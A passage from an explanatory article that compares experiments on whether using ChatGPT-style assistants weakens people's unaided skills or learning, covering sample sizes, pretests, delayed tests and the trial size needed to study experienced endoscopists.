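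Published sample sizes for this experiment differ, mostly because they count participants at different stages. The researchers randomly assigned 986 consultants, of whom 573 began and 487 completed both tasks. A newer version of the paper, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gives 573 in its abstract, while BCG's website gives 480. Of those who began, 87% of the ChatGPT group and 83% of the control group finished. The researchers' only measure from before the experiment was self-rated coding skill, so they could check only roughly whether the finishers in each group were alike. They also recalculated the main results under worst-case assumptions about who had left, similar to the calculation above for the fraction experiment, and the advantage with ChatGPT remained.

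Without a skill pretest, equal scores on the five questions could mean that both groups learned a similar amount or that neither learned anything. The older version concludes that people retained "little to no knowledge". The newer one says only that there is no evidence the ChatGPT group knew more, which is all the data support.

| Experiment | People in the analysis | Time with AI | Skill pretest | What a lower unaided score would mean |
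|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 305, 585 and 168 | About 10 minutes | None in the first; three problems or one question in the others | Weaker use of an old skill, through less practice or less effort |
| Maier and colleagues | 704 | Ten problems | None | The same |
| Wu and colleagues | 124 | 20 minutes | About 8 minutes of puzzles | Slower learning |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | Up to 35 minutes | General Python only | Failure to learn |
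| Wiles and colleagues | 487 | Up to 3 hours | Self-rating only | Failure to learn |

### From minutes to years

None of these experiments tested whether experienced people lose a skill they use at work. Their results also can't simply be extrapolated to longer use. If every ten minutes with a chatbot lowered performance by another 6 percentage points, people would be unable to do fractions after about two hours, so the effect must level off or fade. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards and say they don't know how long the effect lasts.

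Fan describes two experiments with delayed tests, which had opposite results. In one, by Barcaui, 120 people took a surprise test 45 days after studying, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without one. In the other, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an AI assistant raised the unaided scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. Both experiments concern learning, so they are more informative about trainees than about experienced workers.

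Experienced staff differ from online participants in ways that probably protect them. They have practised for thousands of hours, and an endoscopist is less likely to give up on a patient than someone earning a few dollars is to skip a fraction problem. But they may use a tool every day for years, so even a slow loss could become large. The short experiments do make a quick change in effort or attention plausible, and such a change might explain the Polish colonoscopy results. It is not inevitable, since in the Othello experiment people who had used a chatbot played about as well alone as those who had not.

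The learning experiments apply more directly when experienced people have to learn something new. Shen and Tamkin's control group did better on average at every level of experience, including among developers with seven or more years of coding. An intelligence analyst with 20 years' service is still a beginner at reading a new type of satellite image, and may first see one with Maven already switched on.

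Measuring a loss among experienced staff would require a much longer trial, with a random half of them getting the tool later. The colonoscopy studies that followed doctors for years had no randomly delayed group. To detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, as in the second fraction experiment, the trial would need about 390 people per group without a baseline test, or 200 with a baseline that correlated 0.7 with the final score. Over two years that correlation might drop to 0.5, raising the number to about 295 per group. Few hospitals have that many endoscopists, so several would have to run the trial together and agree on an unaided test before any of them switched the detector on.
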